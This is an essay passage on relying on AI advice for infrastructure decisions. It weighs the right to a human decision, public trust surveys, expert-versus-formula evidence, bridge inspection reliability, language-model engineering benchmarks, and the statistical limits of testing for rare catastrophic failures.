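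Under that arrangement, agreeing takes less work than disagreeing, and the claimant can't tell whether the stated reasons are the referee's own. The same could happen with a planning report that a language model drafts and a council adopts. Residents would receive several pages of reasons, but there might be no official who had thought about them and could defend them at a hearing.

### A right to a human decision

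Legal scholars have debated a stronger version of the argument, that people have a right to a decision by a human being. Article 22 of the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives individuals the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right would rarely help in a dispute about a flood scheme, because an official who takes advice from a model still makes the decision, and the scheme affects a whole area rather than singling out one person.

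In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020) examines four justifications for such a right: human decisions are more accurate across the population, individuals have an interest in taking part and giving their reasons, machines fail to reason or to consider each case individually, and machine decisions harm society, particularly through their effects on the distribution of power. He concludes that none of them justifies a general right.

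One of his arguments concerns dignity. Someone who goes before an overworked official may face a hasty judgement, personal dislike and the embarrassment of having a powerful stranger discuss their failings. A machine's indifference might be easier to bear. The law professor Cary Coglianese endorses this reasoning in *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, and adds that many people already prefer automated services in private life, such as apps for selling a used car.

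In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) object to justifying machine decisions by pointing to how bad human ones are. They argue that such comparisons overlook the special emotional and moral considerations involved in decisions about people. Their objection is strongest when an official must judge a person's circumstances, and has very little force when the task is to estimate whether a pipe is lead.

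Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. Such a decision must respect due process, privacy and equality, as well as use probabilities that match observed frequencies. But he makes an exception for decisions that involve morally charged judgements, which matters for infrastructure, and for those where there is nothing suitable to predict. Machines should not make either kind. Coglianese also makes an exception for fundamental value choices.

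Huq wrote about decisions that give benefits to individuals or use coercion against them, so applying his argument to flood schemes extends it. Applied this way, it favours splitting the decision. Estimating flood depth is a prediction, and his reasoning gives no ground for preferring a human estimate to a better machine one. Choosing between protecting 1,000 expensive homes and protecting 1,800 cheaper ones is a moral judgement, so it falls within his exception.

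More recent work also moves away from insisting on a human decision-maker. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the right has failed to serve any of its purposes, from accuracy to dignity. He wants the law to foster human agency in other ways besides keeping a human in the loop. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process. A household left outside a flood scheme would gain more from such a right than from knowing that a person had signed the decision, because it could challenge the flood map, the house prices or the decision to rank by house prices.

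### What the public accepts

According to Shany (2023), campaigners for new human rights have generally justified them with moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support. Shany applies the same criteria to the right to a human decision. Surveys and experiments give some idea of the political support for that right, but few are about infrastructure. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI. Twenty-one were about public administration and ten were about self-driving vehicles, but the review had no category for infrastructure.

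The closest evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. *The Public Algorithms Survey in Allegheny County* (Lin, Schwanke and colleagues, 2023) reports the answers of 1,566 residents in April and May 2021. Seventy-one percent agreed that governments should use algorithms in transportation, compared with 55 percent for public health and 37 percent for both criminal justice and social services. But residents also had concerns about government use of algorithms: 73 percent were concerned about a lack of transparency, and 65 percent that the public would have too little involvement in creating and maintaining the tools.

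The residents came from a registry of research volunteers, and about one in five of those invited took part. The researchers weighted the answers to match the county's population, but volunteers may still differ from other residents. The question about transportation was broad. The local algorithm that most people recognised was smart traffic lights, which 52 percent had heard of, so their approval may reflect views on traffic signals more than views on using algorithms to choose which bridge to repair first. Non-white respondents were two to three times as likely as white respondents to strongly oppose algorithms across public sectors.

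Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest's *Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness* describes two Belgian experiments, apparently with 891 and 597 participants. Everyone read about three hypothetical federal projects that would use AI to detect road damage, predict tax fraud and follow crowds at events. Some participants also read assurances, which covered legal compliance, ethics and data sources in the first experiment. In the second, the assurances covered fairness and technical security, and included a promise that knowledgeable civil servants would thoroughly evaluate the AI's output before any final decision.

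The assurances made little difference to trust in the projects or support for them. People with privacy concerns or experience of discrimination tended to have lower trust and support, whatever they had read. Because participants judged the three projects together, the results can't show whether they would have accepted the road project more readily on its own. They do suggest that a public body can't expect to win over doubters by announcing that a human will check everything. Human checks may still prevent mistakes, so the results aren't a reason to drop them.

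The remaining studies concern government in general. In April 2019, Starke and Lünich randomly assigned 572 people from a German volunteer panel to read one of three descriptions of how the European Union sets its annual budget. In the first, politicians decided alone. In the second, an AI system decided alone. In the third, the AI system made suggestions and politicians passed them. All three groups saw the same budget.

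People rated the AI deciding alone as less legitimate than politicians deciding alone on every measure. When the AI only advised, ratings of the process and the results did not differ detectably from those for politicians alone. But people felt that citizens had less of a say, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, even though elected politicians still made the decision. Politicians alone also scored low on this measure, averaging 1.90 out of 5. The panel was not representative of Germans, and participants judged a description of the procedure with nothing at stake for them.

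These results fit those of *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector decisions?*, which reports three studies in the United Kingdom. People wanted AI to carry considerably less weight than politicians, citizens or human experts, and preferred it to advise those groups rather than decide alone. By contrast, Dutch adults often saw algorithmic decision-making as fairer than human decision-making in a 2020 survey by Helberger, Araujo and de Vreese, cited by Lin and colleagues. Someone could hold both views, since a procedure can treat everyone alike without giving them a say.

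The newest large survey, by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, covered representative samples of adults in 33 member countries and five countries applying to join (OECD 2026, results for Belgium). *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (OECD 2026) reports how confident people were in 2025 about six things that governments might achieve when they use AI. On average across member countries, 35 percent were confident in none of the six, and 22 percent in five or six.

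| Expected of government use of AI | Confident |
|---|---|
| Services better tailored to individuals | 43% |
| Lower costs | 42% |
| Human oversight and final say in critical areas | 37% |
| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35% |
| Openness about where AI is used | 34% |
| Protection of personal information | 32% |

More people expected useful results than expected a fair and open process, which is roughly what the argument from legitimacy would predict. Opinion on human oversight was almost evenly divided, with 36 percent not confident that governments would maintain it. Confidence that the government would regulate new technologies properly was the strongest predictor of optimism about its use of AI. As in Belgium, people's view of the government seemed to matter more than the features of any particular system.

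Horvath, James and colleagues (2025), in *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, ran an experiment in the United Kingdom on AI that processes permit applications, varying several features of the system at once. People found it fairer and more acceptable when it had an appeals system, was more accurate and was more transparent. This supports the demand for a route of appeal, although a flood scheme affects a whole town rather than a single permit applicant.

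*Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2024) reports two Dutch experiments in which any kind of explanation raised trust. If people respond to the effort of explaining rather than to what the explanation contains, a council could gain trust by giving reasons that would not hold up if challenged. A rise in trust is therefore poor evidence that a decision has been properly justified.

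### Trust in professionals who use AI

Most residents never see a model's output. They hear from an engineer or official who has used it, and there is little evidence on how far people trust such intermediaries. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows under Epistemic Dependence*, had 157 people plan a schedule of university courses with a simulated human adviser. In some versions the adviser worked alone, in others he or she asked an AI system to check the plan, and in the rest the AI monitored the conversation automatically. The adviser sometimes missed an invalid course, but everyone ended up with a correct schedule.

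People who had seen a mistake trusted the adviser less and were less willing to use the adviser again. Seeing the AI catch the mistake did not make them trust the AI more. Whether and how the adviser used AI did not significantly affect trust in the adviser, but each of the six groups had only about 26 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

If the same holds for infrastructure, residents will continue to blame the engineer or official they deal with when a model contributes to a mistake. That suits people who want a named person to answer for decisions. It also gives officials a reason to care about the quality of advice they did not produce. However, the experiment involved neither engineers nor public bodies, and choosing a wrong course does a student far less harm than a flood does to a household.

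### Are human decisions any more open?

Critics reply that the argument compares AI with an ideal public body. Real infrastructure decisions are often opaque and political. A council may choose a scheme because it runs through a marginal district, and leave that reason out of its published report. Huq doubts that machines are harder to understand than people, and Coglianese quotes his observation that legislatures routinely make far-reaching changes without adequately justifying them. In the OECD survey, only 32 percent of respondents thought their government would be likely to adopt proposals from a public consultation, and 31 percent felt the political system let people like them have a say.

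A model with explicit numerical value weights could make the decision more open. In the flood example, suppose the council counts each unit of damage to the cheaper homes as worth w units of damage to the expensive ones. Scheme B is better when 360 × w exceeds 400, or when w is above about 1.11. Anyone who thinks a loss hurts the poorer households at least 12 percent more should prefer B. Residents can dispute that number, which they can't do with a councillor's private reasons.

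This is a good answer to the charge that models necessarily conceal values, but only if the council chooses the weights honestly and publishes them. Officials who have already settled on scheme A can try different values of w until A comes out ahead. Choosing the weight before anyone runs the comparison would make that harder. Published weights also cover only the factors in the model. If the model leaves out the school in scheme B's area, or the fact that the same neighbourhood missed out last time, residents need a way to get those things considered.

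The reply therefore affects what a public body should do more than whether it should be involved. Somebody still has to choose w, and a supplier or an engineer has no better claim to do so than anyone else in town. Once the council has chosen it, the argument from values gives councillors no reason to overrule the forecast. Whether a street will flood is a question of fact, so a councillor can't reject the flood map because residents dislike it. If those residents have photographs of the last flood that contradict the map, the council should send the photographs to whoever runs the model.

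## The case for relying on advice that beats the available alternative

Other people think a bridge owner or water utility should rely on an AI model if decisions made with its advice turn out better than decisions made with whatever they would otherwise use, which may be an experienced inspector, an old spreadsheet or a guess. If false alarms are equally common, a model that finds 70 percent of dangerous cracks is worth using where inspectors find 50 percent, but not where they find 90 percent.

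People who hold this view see no reason for an engineer or a councillor to overrule a forecast that is better than their own. They can still accept that somebody must answer for a decision and that a council should choose whom to protect first. Much of their case depends on evidence that unaided experts perform worse than most people assume.

### Experts against formulas

The first evidence came from psychology. In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting behaviour, such as whether a parolee would reoffend. A clinician could study the person's file and form a judgement, or a clerk could enter a few facts from it into a formula. Meehl reviewed about 20 studies, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the clinician or better.

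William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies of health and human behaviour in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, published in 2000. Formulas were about 10 percent more accurate than clinicians on average. They did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians did substantially better in 6 to 16 percent. Clinicians did worse relative to the formulas when they had information from an interview. This counts against the argument that engineers should decide because they know things the data leave out, since extra information can also mislead.

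A formula always weighs the same facts the same way, but a clinician may weigh them differently from one day to the next. In 1970, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg fitted formulas to clinicians' diagnoses and found that the formulas were usually slightly more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. A neural network trained on inspectors' bridge ratings might similarly average out some of their inconsistencies, but it would keep any error that most inspectors share.

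Most of these studies concern patients, students and offenders, whose outcomes the researchers could learn. They give good reason to test engineers' judgement against a model, but they can't show which would be more accurate about a bridge.

### Believing a result nobody can follow

In 1979 the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out reliabilism, a more general defence of relying on a process because it works. On this view, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs. Someone who recognises a friend across the street is justified in believing it is her friend, even if she can't explain how she recognised the face.

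Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied this idea to computer simulations in *Grounds for Trust* in 2018. A large simulation involves far too many steps for anyone to follow. They argue that a person is nevertheless justified in believing its result if the simulation is reliable, a view they call computational reliabilism. They give four sources of evidence for reliability:

- **Verification and validation:** People check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements.
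- **Robustness analysis:** They check whether the result survives changes in the model's assumptions.
- **History:** They look at where similar simulations have succeeded and failed.
- **Expert knowledge:** They draw on the judgement of people who build and use such simulations.

Under computational reliabilism, a utility would be justified in believing a pipe model's probabilities once crews had checked enough of them by digging. This conflicts with North Carolina's rule that engineers must be able to reproduce an AI output.

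The account fits some software better than others. A program that calculates the forces in a frame uses equations that engineers have tested for generations. A network that rates photographs of bridge decks has no such equations, so its users need more evidence from validation and past use. In a 2021 paper on medical AI, Durán and Karin Jongsma argue that doctors need reliable results to be justified in acting on them, but that reliability alone is not enough. A bridge owner likewise needs to know the consequences of a mistake as well as how often the model is right.

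### How reliable are bridge inspectors?

The alternative to AI advice on bridges is visual inspection by people, which the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) tested before much AI advice was available. FHWA's *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges, Volume I* (2001) reports the first comprehensive study of the inspection process since national standards took effect in 1971. Forty-nine inspectors from 25 state agencies carried out ten tasks on seven bridges. Six of the tasks were routine inspections, two were in-depth inspections, and two followed the procedures of each inspector's own state.

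In the routine inspections, all the inspectors rated the same decks, superstructures and substructures from 0 to 9. On average, each part received between four and five different ratings. FHWA predicted from this spread that only 68 percent of ratings would fall within one point of the average, and 95 percent within two. Inspectors also tended to rate parts in good condition too low and parts in poor condition too high. The high ratings could delay repairs to the bridges that most need them.

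The in-depth inspections went worse. Inspectors examined welded details with small crack indications more than 300 times, and correctly identified the indications 12 times. Seven inspectors made all 12 identifications, and the other 37 who completed the task made none.

On another bridge, 22 teams mapped where the concrete deck had begun to separate in layers. FHWA put the damaged area at about 19 percent of the deck, and only five teams came within five percentage points of that. The teams marked such different places that their maps together covered 69 percent of the deck. But the areas that at least five teams marked came to 21 percent of the deck and matched FHWA's map fairly well. Pooling several independent inspections gave a much better answer than most teams reached alone. An owner with no AI model could use the same method, but it would require more inspections.

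A newer study tested crack detection but did not repeat the ratings experiment. Campbell, Snyder and colleagues (2019), in *Probability of Detection Study for Visual Inspection of Steel Bridges*, hung steel specimens from a frame 25 feet above the ground to imitate a highway bridge. Thirty inspectors examined painted specimens from a lift, looking for 70 known cracks. They found 46 on average, or 65 percent, with individual totals ranging from 22 to 60. Each inspector also reported between 14 and 268 cracks where there was no known defect.

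Longer cracks were easier to find, but a crack had to be 5.5 inches long before inspectors had a 90 percent chance of detecting it. More experienced inspectors did slightly worse, if anything. Campbell and colleagues concluded that inspectors should have to pass a practical test, because none of the factors they measured predicted performance well. The inspectors knew they were being tested and that any specimen could contain a crack, so they may have looked harder than they normally would.

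These results also complicate the case for leaving decisions with a licensed engineer. In an FHWA survey, 60 percent of responding states said a professional engineer was on site for less than 40 percent of inspections. An engineer in the office who rejects a model's rating may therefore be relying on an inspector's rating of unknown accuracy.

Even if inspectors perform poorly, a model may be no better. To find out, a bridge owner would have to have the model and the inspectors assess the same bridges, use more reliable tests to establish where the cracks are, and count both missed cracks and false alarms.

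### Cost forecasts and the outside view

Planners' cost forecasts are also inaccurate, and they are usually too low. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl compared estimated and actual costs for 258 transport projects. Nearly nine in ten cost more than estimated. The average overrun was 45 percent for rail, 34 percent for bridges and tunnels, and 20 percent for roads. Forecasts had not improved over the 70 years the data covered.

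Flyvbjerg and his colleagues measured cost overruns from the estimate officials had when they decided to build. Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui objected in 2018 that such estimates come before much of the design work, so part of the apparent overrun reflects changes to the project. Their objection affects how much blame planners deserve, but a council deciding whether to build has only the early estimate and still needs to know how far the final cost is likely to exceed it.

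Reference class forecasting is a simple statistical method for correcting project cost estimates. It grew out of work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people planning a task concentrate on its details and neglect how similar tasks turned out. Considering those outcomes is called taking the outside view. An analyst chooses a class of similar finished projects, works out the distribution of their overruns, and raises the new estimate enough to give the funder an acceptable chance of staying within budget.

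Guidance for the UK's Department for Transport in 2004 recommended adding 40 percent to the cost estimate for a rail project to have a 50 percent chance of staying within budget, or 57 percent to have an 80 percent chance. An analyst can apply these increases knowing only the original estimate and that the project is a railway.

An early use of the method, on a planned tram line in Edinburgh, raised the promoter's estimate from £320 million to £400 million. The city ended up spending £776 million, though on a somewhat different route, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Some overruns are expected even with a good reference class, since an 80 percent estimate leaves one project in five over budget.

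In a 2016 comparison using data from real projects, Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke found that reference class forecasting predicted both cost and duration better than common project-management methods. There is much less evidence on machine learning. Studies of machine-learning cost models usually report how far predictions fall from final costs or contract prices, and seldom compare them with planners' forecasts for the same projects. A useful comparison would limit the model to information available when each original estimate was made. It would also include reference class forecasting, since the owner has no reason to buy the model if adding a fixed percentage to the estimate works just as well.

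Better forecasts also can't correct an estimate that somebody wants kept low. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues concluded that deliberate misrepresentation explained the underestimates better than honest error did. A promoter who needs a low figure to win approval has little interest in an accurate model, but the ministry paying for the project should want one.

### How well AI systems do on engineering tasks

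Language models score very differently on published engineering tests depending on whether they can call a solver, a program that calculates the answer from physical equations. The table gives the main scores from 2026.

| Test | Date | Help available | Correct or successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues: civil engineering images and records | 2026, with models from 2025 or earlier | None | 71.1% for the best model |
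| Tripathi and colleagues: power-flow questions | July 2026 | None | 41.3–49.3% |
| The same power-flow questions | July 2026 | Solver | 97.3–100% |
| Qin and colleagues: structural analysis | July 2026 | Solver and general instructions | 4.0–40.0%, average 22.0% |
| The same structural analysis tasks | July 2026 | Solver and a structural engineering workflow | 50.0–97.3%, average 82.9% |

*CivilBench* (Yuan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models that can interpret images as well as text. The models did best on questions about hazards, causes and repairs, where two scored 88.3 percent. They were weaker at judging damage from a photograph, such as how much of a surface it covered, and the best score was 60.5 percent. They scored lowest on a task without images, in which they were given a few records labelled by severity and had to pick the most and least severe cases in a new set. No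 model succeeded more than 37.8 percent of the time. An owner deciding which bridge to repair first needs a similar ability to compare severity. Newer models may do better.

*VeraGrid-Agent* (Tripathi, Mohsenian-Rad and Raissi, 2026) tested seven models on 150 multiple-choice questions about a small power distribution network. Each question had four options, so guessing would score about 25 percent. Without a solver, every model got fewer than half right. When the models could write an input file, run the solver and read its results, three answered every question correctly. Most of the few remaining errors came from misusing the results, such as counting the power lost in a line at only one end.

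Given these results, the Institution of Structural Engineers' advice not to let language models calculate seems incomplete. The Institution supported its advice by publishing a ChatGPT answer that also listed writing code for calculations among the models' strengths. A model that runs a solver does something similar, and leaves the arithmetic to the solver.

However, the models used the same solver that produced the answer key. A score of 100 percent therefore shows that a model can operate the solver and read its output, but not that the solver's description of a network matches the actual cables.

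A solver alone is also not enough. Qin, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *StructureClaw*, asked nine AI systems, all equipped with a solver, to turn written requests into structural models, analyse them and report the results. With general instructions, the systems produced a structural model in 87 percent of attempts, but it matched the reference structure in only 25 percent. Someone who checked only that a model had been produced would usually have accepted a wrong one. A workflow with specialised structural instructions and checks raised complete success from 22.0 to 82.9 percent on average. Even then, systems succeeded on all three attempts at the same task only 67.3 percent of the time.

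Real projects are also longer than most tests. *A Novel Multi-Agent Architecture to Reduce Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a realistic structural model can take hundreds or thousands of steps to build, and that errors accumulate. A system that gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time has a 37 percent chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error if nothing catches its mistakes.

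Trashchenkov's *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) covers a wider range of work, with 41 kinds of power-engineering task. A program recalculates the consequences of each answer and ignores the explanation, so persuasive writing cannot earn credit for an unsafe proposal. In June 2026, the strongest systems scored near the maximum, but the tasks are compact, and Trashchenkov does not claim that they measure competence at industrial scale. When every system failed the same task, the cause was sometimes a mistake in the test. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026) uses a similar independent check for studies that identify which pairs of failures would overload a small test grid.

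All these scores measure agreement with a correct answer or a set of engineering checks. To decide whether a system beats the available alternative, a firm would also need to know how well its own engineers do on the same tasks with the same solver and how long they take.

### When to act on a warning

Suppose a bridge's owner is warned that it may collapse within the year. Let p be the probability of collapse, C the cost of closing the bridge for the year, and L the loss if it collapses in use. Keeping the bridge open costs p × L on average, so closing it is cheaper when p × L exceeds C, or when p exceeds C / L.

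If closing the bridge costs 2 million and a collapse would cost 500 million, the owner should close it when the probability of collapse is above 2 / 500, or 0.4 percent. Keeping it open costs 5 million on average if that probability is 1 percent, which is more than the cost of closure, but only 0.5 million if it is 0.1 percent.

The rule for suspect pipes looks different only because its L already accounted for the cost of digging. Here L is the full loss from a collapse, and the owner pays for the closure whether or not the bridge would have fallen.

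The rule assumes that closure prevents the whole loss and that the owner cares only about average costs. A cheaper measure that prevents part of the loss has its own threshold. If a weight limit costs 0.3 million and halves the chance of collapse, it is better than doing nothing when p exceeds 0.3 / (0.5 × 500), or 0.12 percent. The 500 million includes a value for lives, which a public body has to set.

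The owner could also send inspectors before deciding, but the value of their check depends on how often they find the fault in question. Suppose a model gives a 1 percent chance that a hidden crack will bring the bridge down, and inspectors have a 65 percent chance of finding such a crack, the average in the 2019 study. If they find nothing, and they never raise false alarms, the probability falls to about 0.35 percent, just below the threshold for closure. If they have only a 4 percent chance of finding it, roughly the rate for small weld cracks in FHWA's study, finding nothing lowers the probability only to 0.96 percent, and the bridge should still close.

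It is hard to know whether a probability as small as 0.4 percent is right, and high accuracy on ordinary bridges helps very little. Suppose two of 1,000 bridges collapse in a year. One model gave every bridge a 0.1 percent chance of collapse, and another gave every bridge 1 percent. Both in effect predicted that every bridge would stand, so both were right about 998 of them, or 99.8 percent. But an owner following the rule would keep every bridge open on the first model's advice and lose 1 billion in the two collapses, or close them all on the second model's advice at a cost of 2 billion.

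Checking a model's calibration on common problems doesn't show whether its estimates of rare failures are reliable either. A model may be well calibrated when it gives a bridge deck a 30 percent chance of needing repair and still be wrong by a factor of ten about the chance of collapse, and few owners have enough bridges to detect that error from collapses alone. The results-based position is easiest to apply where failures are common enough to compare predictions with outcomes.

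### The unusual case

Critics object that a model can be better on average and still be wrong to follow in a particular case. Meehl himself gave the example of a formula that predicts very reliably that a certain professor will go to the cinema on a given evening. Anyone who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. Similarly, if a truck hit a bridge yesterday, an engineer shouldn't rely on a model given only last year's photographs.

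*Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (2026) describes four AI agents that performed well overall on three planning tasks. In one task, they used software to study what would happen if parts of the power grid failed. For some failures, such software finds no way to operate the grid within its limits, which any power engineer would recognise as a possible blackout. But the agents prioritised failures that raised costs, because the instructions mentioned cost first. The agent that finished in the fewest rounds missed a critical failure altogether, which would matter more to an operator facing that failure than a good average score.

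Supporters reply that experts see too many exceptions. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reported that when clinicians could override a formula's predictions, they made more of them worse than better. The engineer judging service lines probably had a reason each time she rejected the model's advice, but she was wrong more often than right. An owner who records the reason for each override and its result can learn which kinds of reason lead to better decisions.

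The reply is weaker when the case belongs to a group for which the model has no track record. Philosophers have raised a related difficulty for reliabilism, called the generality problem. Any single prediction belongs to many groups, and the model may be reliable for some and unreliable for others. A model that rates 95 percent of a state's bridges correctly may do much worse on the state's 12 timber bridges, so someone who relies on the 95 percent figure for a timber bridge is using the wrong average. The engineer may have no track record on timber bridges either, but she may understand how timber decays, and the owner can ask her to explain her reasoning and test the wood.

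An engineer has good grounds to override a model when she knows a specific fact that was not given to the model and clearly affects the outcome, such as the truck. A general feeling that this bridge is different is much weaker evidence, though it may be enough to justify a precaution. Because 250 needless closures cost as much as one collapse, she should close the bridge only if she thinks the chance of collapse is above 0.4 percent. If the model's estimate is 0.05 percent and she thinks a new crack raises the chance above 0.4 percent, she should close the bridge, even though she still thinks it will almost certainly stand. If the model's estimate is 5 percent, she needs evidence strong enough to cut the probability by a factor of more than 12 before keeping the bridge open.

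## The case that testing cannot justify reliance where failure is rare and catastrophic

Some specialists in software reliability believe that no feasible amount of testing could justify relying on a system to avoid the rarest and worst failures. They accept that the system may be excellent, but argue that nobody could know this until people had used it for a very long time.

The argument comes from two 1993 papers about computers that control aircraft, nuclear plants and other dangerous equipment. Littlewood and Strigini, both academics, wrote *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, and Butler and Finelli, both NASA engineers, wrote *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Both papers discuss failure rates of around one in a billion, which regulators demanded of critical aircraft systems. Butler and Finelli calculated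 that if a system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait about 114 years, on average, to see the first failure.

Infrastructure owners need less extreme figures, but they have the same problem. Suppose an owner uses a model each year to decide which of 10,000 bridges are safe to leave open. If one in 1,000 of them collapses after the model has cleared it, the owner loses ten bridges a year. To lose only one a century, the owner needs an annual collapse rate of one in a million.

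### What a clean record can show

Suppose a model has advised on n independent cases without a dangerous mistake. If the probability of such a mistake is p, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit on p is the value at which a clean record would have had only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit on p is about 3/n. A clean record of 3,000 cases therefore supports the claim that the model makes a dangerous mistake no more than once in 1,000 cases.

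A single mistake weakens the claim considerably, because it raises the limit to about 4.7/n, the value of p at which there would be a 5 percent chance of seeing at most one mistake in n cases. After 3,000 cases, one mistake raises the limit from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630, and the owner needs about 1,700 more cases without a mistake to get back to 1 in 1,000.

| Claimed limit on the mistake rate | Cases needed with no mistakes | With one mistake | With two mistakes |
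|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 6.3 million |

If each bridge counts as one case a year, the owner of 10,000 bridges would need 300 years without a mistake to support a claimed error rate of one in a million cases.

In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) recommend against restarting the test count from zero after correcting a model's mistake, although a developer will want to do so. They cite work from 1997 showing that it is more cautious to keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume that the correction made no difference.

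Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by a different method. They showed that an observer who starts with no opinion about a program, and sees it run for some time without failing, should give it only an even chance of running that long again without failing. Better statistics would not help much, they argued, because the problem is a shortage of evidence. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate extremely high reliability.

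How much testing can show depends on the system, the evidence people can collect about it and how much they can afford to spend. Littlewood and Strigini did not claim that testing stops working at a particular failure rate. Looking back in 2011 in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they complained that even sympathetic readers credited them with a fixed limit of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000.

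### Fast computers don't supply the answers

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs, and it seems to fit AI advice well. A flight computer handles about ten inputs a second, so testing it to the required standard at the speed of real use takes over a million years. If a system received only one input a month, and each took a tenth of a second to test, testers could reach the same standard in 16 days. A model that rates each bridge once a year also receives inputs rarely, and a computer could run it on 3 million bridges within days.

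But the testers also have to know the right answer for each bridge, and nobody has records of 3 million bridges with their true condition. Engineers could simulate the bridges instead, but the answers would be only as good as the simulation. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but thought the main doubt was then whether the test could be trusted to recognise a failure. The power-flow test that took its answer key from the models' own solver has this weakness.

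### Similar assets fail together

The 3/n limit applies only if the cases are independent, and bridges that one contractor built to the same design with steel from the same mill are not. If a model is wrong about one of them, it will probably be wrong about others, so checking 50 such bridges provides less evidence than checking 50 independent cases.

Suppose the owner's 3,000 cases consist of 60 clusters of 50 similar bridges. Let m be the number of bridges in a cluster and ρ the correlation between the outcomes of any two bridges in the same cluster. If ρ is 0, knowing one outcome doesn't help predict the other, and if ρ is 1, the two outcomes are always the same.

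If each outcome has variance v, the total for m independent bridges has variance mv. Correlation adds a covariance of ρv for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs, so the variance becomes mv + m(m − 1)ρv, or mv × (1 + (m − 1)ρ). The uncertainty is therefore greater by the factor in brackets, and n cases carry only as much information as this number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With clusters of 50 and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1 + 49 × 0.2, or 10.8. The 3,000 cases then provide only as much information as about 280 independent ones, and the upper limit on the mistake rate rises from 0.1 percent to about 1.1 percent. The owner would need roughly 32,400 cases to support the original claim.

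The formula gives the exact uncertainty of an average, but it is only a rough guide for a record with no mistakes, where the result also depends on how mistakes would cluster. Under the beta-binomial model, a common choice that lets the mistake rate vary between clusters, the same 3,000 cases are worth about 650 independent ones. By either calculation, the correlation removes most of the evidence. A clean record also gives no way to estimate the correlation, because there are no mistakes to compare. The owner has to judge it from what the bridges have in common, or from smaller errors that are frequent enough to count.

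### Outcomes that come late or never

Investment advice takes longest to test. Even if a water authority had 40 completed 50-year demand forecasts from one model, and none had gone badly wrong, the upper limit on the rate of bad forecasts would still be 3/40, or 7.5 percent. No model built this decade has such a record. Analysts can test a new model by giving it only the data available in 1976 and comparing its forecast with what happened, but they already know the outcome and may favour a model that fits it. The 40 forecasts would also not be independent, because recessions and the spread of water-saving appliances affect many towns at once.

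Repairs create a different gap in the record. Suppose a model warns about 20 of an owner's 1,000 bridges, the owner repairs all 20, and no bridge collapses that year. Nobody can tell from this whether all 20 or none would have collapsed without the repairs, so an accurate model would have the same record as one that raised 20 false alarms.

The other 980 bridges provide some evidence, because none of them collapsed. This puts the upper limit on the yearly chance that a cleared bridge falls at about 0.3 percent, just below the 0.4 percent at which the owner in the earlier example should close a bridge. But if these bridges are clustered like the 3,000 cases above, they provide only as much evidence as about 90 independent ones, and the limit rises to 3.3 percent. The lack of collapses may also be weak evidence of the model's accuracy, since most of the bridges would have stood anyway.

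An owner who repairs every bridge a model warns about learns of the model's misses but not its false alarms, which is the reverse of the gap in records of lead pipes.

Engineers can recover some of the missing evidence by examining the steel they remove during a repair, which shows whether the reported crack existed but not whether it would have brought the bridge down. For cheaper assets, such as small water mains, a utility could leave a random sample of the flagged pipes unrepaired and count how many burst, but no responsible owner would do that with a bridge.

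### A new version starts again

A model's track record applies only to the version that produced it. Littlewood and Strigini explained that in ordinary software, fixing one fault can introduce another. The new fault could be worse than the old one by any amount, and the only direct evidence that it is absent is a long period of use without trouble. Retraining a model can change all of its numerical settings, so there is at least as much reason to doubt that the old track record still applies.

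If a utility retrains its model every three months and checks 500 predictions from each version, the upper limit on a version's failure rate cannot fall below 3/500, or 0.6 percent, however many years the programme runs. Engineers who use a commercial language model may have even less evidence, because the supplier can replace the model inside a product at any time.

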